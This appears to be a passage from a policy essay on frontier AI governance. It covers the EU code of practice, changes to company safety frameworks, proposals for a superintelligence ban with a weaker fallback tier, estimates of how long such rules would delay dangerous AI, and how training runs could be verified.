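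The three leaders were already ahead in July 2025, before the code took effect. The companies with the strongest safety practices mostly signed, so the selection bias runs the opposite way from that in Geneva Call's pledge. Since July 2025, Google DeepMind's grade has risen slightly, Anthropic and OpenAI have returned to their earlier grades, and Meta has improved by a third of a grade. xAI, which signed the chapter on safety, has fallen to an F. Changes this small could come from the judges, who set their own weights, or from the two indicators the index added in 2026.

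The index's design also slightly favours signatories. Two of its 37 indicators are whether a company signed the EU code and whether it signed the Seoul commitments, so Meta loses credit for the refusal itself.

On safety frameworks, the code's central subject, Meta received a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F. Mistral has not published a framework. This doesn't prove it broke the code, because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and lets companies send their frameworks to the AI Office without publishing them in full. But it seems at odds with Mistral's promise in Seoul. Z.ai made the same promise and hasn't published a framework either. Five of the seven graded companies that signed in Seoul have published one, and neither of the two that didn't sign has.

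Outside testing follows the old divide more closely. The index's grades for risk assessment, which cover internal and external testing, were C+ for the three leaders, D+ for Meta, D- for xAI and F for the rest. OpenAI scored well for the range of outside groups that test its models. Meta publishes reports on its models' risks, similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's "system cards", including one for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but xAI and Mistral did not.

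The clearest broken promises came from the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged in some form to pause voluntarily if a model came close to their limits, and by mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges. Some made restraint depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had replaced it. Three of the four had signed the code, which evidently did not stop them from retreating. SB 53 may have contributed, for the reason given above, but competition explains the change more directly and is the reason some of the companies gave.

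According to the institute, the Chinese developers' grades largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own initiative. The companies leave safety to the government, which the reviewers called "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. The EU rules still apply to them if they offer models in Europe. The American rules may exclude some of them, since a laboratory can produce a strong model with revenue and training runs that are both below the thresholds.

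### What moved Meta

Meta has moved towards the code since refusing it, though its first safety framework came earlier. The framework dates from 3 February 2025, five months before the code and a week before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the Seoul promise. No law required a framework then, so the most likely cause is the promise itself or the embarrassment of arriving in Paris without one.

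The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed in April 2026. It adds loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, to the risks that Meta tests for. It also names the executives who decide on releases and commits Meta to a report with every frontier model.

Parts of Meta's framework match the code too closely for coincidence. Signatories must review their frameworks every twelve months, or earlier if they have good reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that they have stopped following it. The review must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the following year. Meta's framework has the same interval and the same two grounds for an early review, and its reviews also consider the company's plans for the following year.

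Other parts match SB 53, a California law that applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Meta adopted that figure as one of its tests for a frontier model. The law requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and Meta now plans to give such summaries to "relevant authorities".

The law is the most plausible reason for these matches. Meta had to comply with California law from January 2026 and faced EU enforcement that August, and the easiest way to prove its own methods adequate was to borrow procedures the regulators had already accepted. By not signing, it stayed free to depart from them later and avoided committing to the copyright chapter.

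Reputation and new management may also have played a part. Meta spent fourteen months rebuilding its AI division under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who might have tightened its procedures anyway. Evidence that customers pushed Meta is hard to find. The company also does not reject EU codes on principle, since it accepted a separate one on labelling AI-made content in the summer of 2026 (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*).

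The same revision made the framework looser in one respect and stricter in another. It changed the instruction for a model at the "critical" level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the "high" level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But a model now reaches those levels if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" one. In July 2026 Meta (2026) rated its model Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk before safeguards, judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released it. The old framework might have given the model a lower rating, so it isn't clear that the looser instruction is what allowed the release.

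### The industry's case against the code

Kaplan's charge that the code goes beyond the Act has some merit. The code's drafters reply, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that companies may comply with the Act in other ways. But a code is less voluntary when companies that refuse it face closer scrutiny, and the dispute over the Hugging Face attack shows that lawyers disagree about where the Act's duties begin.

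Kaplan also warned that the rules would hold back the development of AI in Europe. So far the signatories have not visibly suffered. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that when Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, it presented the model as having caught up with ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed more than a year earlier. But enforcement had then been running for only ten weeks, so the period when the rules could cost signatories the most has barely begun. Smaller firms, which have fewer lawyers, may also feel the cost more than OpenAI does.

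The companies that asked for a delay to the AI Act got part of what they wanted. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU rules already cover, according to Yicai. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

A more serious weakness, which the code's corporate critics don't mention, is that signatories set their own limits, do most of their own testing and decide whether the results are acceptable. The AI Office can now demand the evidence and test models itself, but 36 people cannot do that for every frontier model, and developers know far more about their models than the office does.

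## Would a fallback tier work for a pause or ban on superintelligence?

The codes and laws that now apply to frontier AI companies don't forbid them from building more powerful models. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to ban this, at least for superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially every kind of mental work. No government has joined such a ban and no formal negotiations on one have begun, so there are no holdouts to study. The evidence consists of proposals, a few voluntary steps by companies and some early talks between the United States and China.

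### What the strict proposals say about outsiders

The best-known demand is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 700 people signed at the launch, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, soon counted over 15,000 signatories. The one-sentence statement doesn't name the governments that would impose the prohibition or include a proposal for dealing with one that refuses.

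A far more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training and stop research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could still use today's AI. The coalition would track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

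The draft has no weaker rule for outsiders. Members could act against any state they had good evidence was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage. A state could still refrain from building superintelligence without joining, but it would do so under threat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

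An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows some principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical treaty bans members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, and a computing treaty could likewise ban members from trading advanced chips with non-members.

Conditional treaties would let training continue if developers met certain requirements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, recommends a treaty that would require outside audits for training above a set amount of computation and let AI safety institutes order a pause if they found the risk unacceptable. Some of the plans it reviews have several thresholds. Bilge's plan would reserve models trained with more than 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10^25,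 a quarter of the threshold in California's frontier law. Miotti and Wasil would reserve models above 10^24 for a multinational consortium. As in the two-tier plans for autonomous weapons, the tiers all belong to one treaty, so a state that refused to join would be bound by none of them.

### Modest rules that could serve as a fallback

In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up.

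*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has the fullest set of rules that could serve as a fallback. It outlines a law under which companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a training run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

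The law would also bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors during a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than people can follow. Amodei rejects the strict tier, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and warning against letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

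Six companies have already accepted something milder than a pause or ban. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reported at the end of September 2026 that they had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the companies made promises about superintelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

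*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a more forceful design. An international body would certify states, rather than companies, after checking that their regulators enforced agreed standards. Participating states would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified states, and could deny those states advanced chips. These restrictions would give outsiders a reason to comply, much as the ozone treaty's trade rules did.

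### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A strict treaty would need both the United States and China, but so far they have agreed mainly to talk. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) traces the dialogue to a May summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that later that month, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

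The visit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither appears to have published results from the November round.

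The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was describing a conversation, and the agreement he described doesn't concern the training of new models. The incident channel comes closer to a fallback, because any serious fallback would include a duty to report incidents.

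### An invented pair of rules

Suppose a strict treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law, but lets members keep the models they already have. Fallback rules alongside the treaty impose four duties: assess a model's risks before training it, let outside experts test it, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and wait 90 days before using a markedly stronger model to help develop the next one.

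The holdout state has several strong AI companies and won't stop training while a rival might continue, so it refuses the ban but accepts the fallback. Its companies still train models larger than the treaty allows. For the first 90 days, customers may use each new model, but the engineers building its successor may not.

The holdout company has its headquarters in a country that has accepted neither the ban nor the fallback. It cannot join a treaty, but it can file a pledge containing the same four duties, much as armed groups file pledges with Geneva Call. It has a reason to do so if member states bar companies that don't comply with the fallback from renting computing power or selling to their businesses. A company based in a member state could not choose the fallback instead and could escape the ban only by moving.

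### When harm adds up, and when one actor decides

Some harm from AI adds up across companies. If four developers outside the ban each cause ten serious incidents a year, such as intrusions by runaway agents, and two of them accept fallback rules that halve their incidents, the total falls from 40 to 30. For this kind of harm, the fallback is useful even if the most reckless developer ignores it.

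Superintelligence is different because a single developer that lost control of it could ruin everyone. Even so, partial compliance is worthless only under certain conditions. Suppose two holdouts each have a 2 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and members of the ban have none. The chance that at least one holdout causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4 percent. If the fallback halves the risk of each holdout that accepts it, the total drops to about 3 percent if one accepts and about 2 percent if both do. When risks are small, independent and similar in size, they add up almost exactly as the incidents did.

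If one holdout has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 1 percent chance, the combined risk is 20.8 percent. Halving the safer one's risk lowers the total only to 20.4 percent, while halving the dangerous one's lowers it to 10.9 percent. The fallback's value therefore depends on which holdouts accept it. Voluntary rules have mostly attracted those that needed them least, as the EU's code did among AI companies. Geneva Call's pledge is the main exception, but the groups that signed it wanted recognition that only outsiders could give them.

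### How much time a modest step buys

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, an unusually clear example of a modest step. In the announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

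Anthropic put off one large training run while its research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). By this estimate, one leading company must delay for two or three weeks to postpone those capabilities by one day.

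A waiting period does better because it applies to model after model and slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout that period, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

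These estimates can be applied to the invented pair. Suppose the leading state would build a dangerous system in month 12 and its nearest rival in month 21. That nine-month gap is the middle of Amodei's range for China. Suppose also that the fallback delays whoever follows it by four months, and that the ban permanently stops its members from building such a system.

| Rules | Leader | Rival | First dangerous system | Time gained |
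|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 21 | Month 12 | 0 |
| Fallback only, both accept | Month 16 | Month 25 | Month 16 | 4 months |
| Ban only, leader joins | Never | Month 21 | Month 21 | 9 months |
| Both, leader bans and rival takes fallback | Never | Month 25 | Month 25 | 13 months |
| Both, leader downgrades | Month 16 | Month 25 | Month 16 | 4 months |

A ban paired with a fallback delays superintelligence the longest. But if the leading state downgrades from the ban to the fallback, the delay shrinks by nine months, more than twice the four months that the fallback added. Losing a small member had little effect on the overall result of the mine ban. The arrival of superintelligence depends on whichever state is fastest, so a defection by the leader undoes most of the gain, while a defection by a state without AI companies changes nothing.

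The table leaves out two things that could matter more than the months. A rival that has been learning from the leader's models may slow down when the leader stops. And if the rival is less careful, a ban that only the leader joins lets the more dangerous developer take the decisive step, nine months later. That is a serious objection to a one-sided ban, and Amodei's warning about authoritarian states is a version of it. The nine months would still be valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control superintelligent systems.

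### Whether anyone could observe the training

The largest training runs are hard to hide completely, although no instrument abroad can detect them as seismometers detect a nuclear test. If an advanced chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so a company could finish it in 90 days with about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. Satellite images and electricity records could reveal a site like that.

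They couldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, inspectors would need chip sales records, access to the site or monitoring devices on the chips themselves. A developer that used only a tenth of the chips to avoid detection would need about two and a half years for the same run. A state could cut that time by splitting the work among many small sites, although coordinating them would slow the run and each additional site would be another place to find evidence.

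A fixed training limit also becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, well under the limit. This is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft also restricts research. But research on a promising idea needs only a small team and modest computers, so the research ban would be much harder to verify than the training limit.

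The fallback has its own verification problem, because its waiting period is hard to check from outside. Outside testers can confirm that they tested a model, and a company can show its risk assessment. But the waiting period, which is the part that delays use of a new model, applies to what engineers do inside the company. Evaluators working there could see whether the engineers had started using the model early, and almost nobody else could. A state that accepted the fallback but kept the evaluators out would be in the position of India and Pakistan in 2002, under rules that nobody could check.

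A state that refuses the ban to protect its secrets is unlikely to welcome foreign evaluators either. It might accept domestic evaluators and share their findings, which is weaker than foreign evaluation but still more than any current agreement between Washington and Beijing provides.

Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland objects that the science of risk assessment is too young to settle disputes about when that has happened, and prefers to cap the computation that companies may spend on AI research. Inspectors can count computation, but to enforce this cap they would also have to tell research apart from other uses.

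### What a holdout would gain

Chips are the most obvious reward, since the United States and its allies control much of the supply of the best ones. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could obtain with a licence. The Commerce Department had tightened the rules that week, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. But offering the H200 gives little leverage if China isn't buying it. Bessent mentioned a "paucity of orders" while China tries to build its own chips, although he thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne).

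Chips are also an awkward reward because they speed up training. The ozone treaty could let Jordan keep trading without helping it to damage the ozone layer, but a state that earns 32,000 more chips by following the fallback can train its next model in 45 days instead of 90, recovering half of its waiting period. Rented computing power would be a better reward because the chips stay in a member's data centre, where the owner can see roughly what the customer is doing and cut off access. The American rules of November 2026 move in the opposite direction.

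Market access works better as leverage on companies, because a company that refuses to join still wants customers in member states. Meta refused to sign the EU's code but adopted procedures that match American and European rules, which suggests that this leverage can work on companies that don't sign. It would work less well on a company that sells mainly at home or to its own country's military.

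A holdout state with strong AI companies may care most about what its rivals do. In return for accepting the fallback, it could ask the ban's members to notify it of incidents and give it evidence that they are halting. They could do both without giving up much, and neither would speed up the holdout's training. Arms control between rivals usually depends on this kind of exchange, and the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on is a small start.

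### Who would downgrade

Most states have no company that could train a model with 10^26 operations. They would give up almost nothing by joining the ban and would have little reason to leave, as with states that never had mines. Their membership would still stop a holdout company from moving its data centres there, but it would not slow the companies already at the frontier.

The United States and China are the states most likely to prefer the fallback, and the only ones whose preference really matters. Trump opposes even modest international regulation. Xi asks for cooperation, but China has not offered to stop training. If a ban and a weaker rule were both open for signature next year, each government would probably choose the weaker rule, which would let it look responsible and keep its companies.

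A state that left an AI ban could also quickly resume what the ban had prohibited. Finland expects to need about two years to replace the mines it destroyed under the landmine treaty, whereas a state that kept its chips could finish a prohibited training run three months after its withdrawal took effect. An AI ban would therefore need a long notice period, and probably control over the chips, before its members could rely on each other.

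### Ban, modest rules or both

Supporters of a ban alone can argue that the fallback would delay superintelligence too briefly. Lifland believes that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown, and the highest estimate of the slowdown from a 90-day wait is five months. If that is right, governments that accept the waiting period would build superintelligence only a few months later and wrongly consider it safe. A weaker rule would also let a developer answer any criticism by pointing to its tests. Opponents of the cluster munitions protocol feared that users of those weapons would deflect criticism in a similar way. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an agreement such as the one Scher and colleagues propose. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would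 resume as slowly as it could without losing.

This plan depends on a government willing to stop development before it has a deal, and neither the US nor China is. Unless one of them stops, the table shows no gain from a ban alone. Such a ban would have to work through stigma, which would be hard to build because campaigners can't photograph a hidden training run.

Important companies already accept parts of the modest rules. Adopting those rules alone would put evaluators inside laboratories now, without giving a less careful rival the lead. It would also avoid delaying the medical and scientific benefits that Amodei expects from AI, as a long halt would. The case for modest rules alone depends on his belief that the right choices can make the risk very small without stopping. It is weaker if companies can loosen their promises, as leading developers did with their pledges to pause, so the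 rules probably have to be law to be worth having.

Pairing a ban with a fallback tier is attractive because it offers some rules for states that refuse to stop. Evaluators working under the fallback could also find the evidence that persuades a government to accept a halt, and would know how to inspect one. The main weakness is that the leading states can choose the easier tier. The ozone treaty avoided this by restricting which states could use its slower schedule, and an AI treaty could similarly exclude states that already have frontier companies from the fallback. Those states could still refuse both tiers, but they couldn't claim the weaker one as their contribution.

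That restriction would work on mid-level AI powers, which need chips and customers from other countries, but not on the United States or China, because nobody else has enough to withhold from them. Those two governments would first have to agree with each other, perhaps on something as modest as the waiting period with evaluators from both sides. Once they had agreed to halt, a fallback with rewards attached would make sense for everyone else. Offering it to the United States and China before then would mostly give them a reason not to halt.
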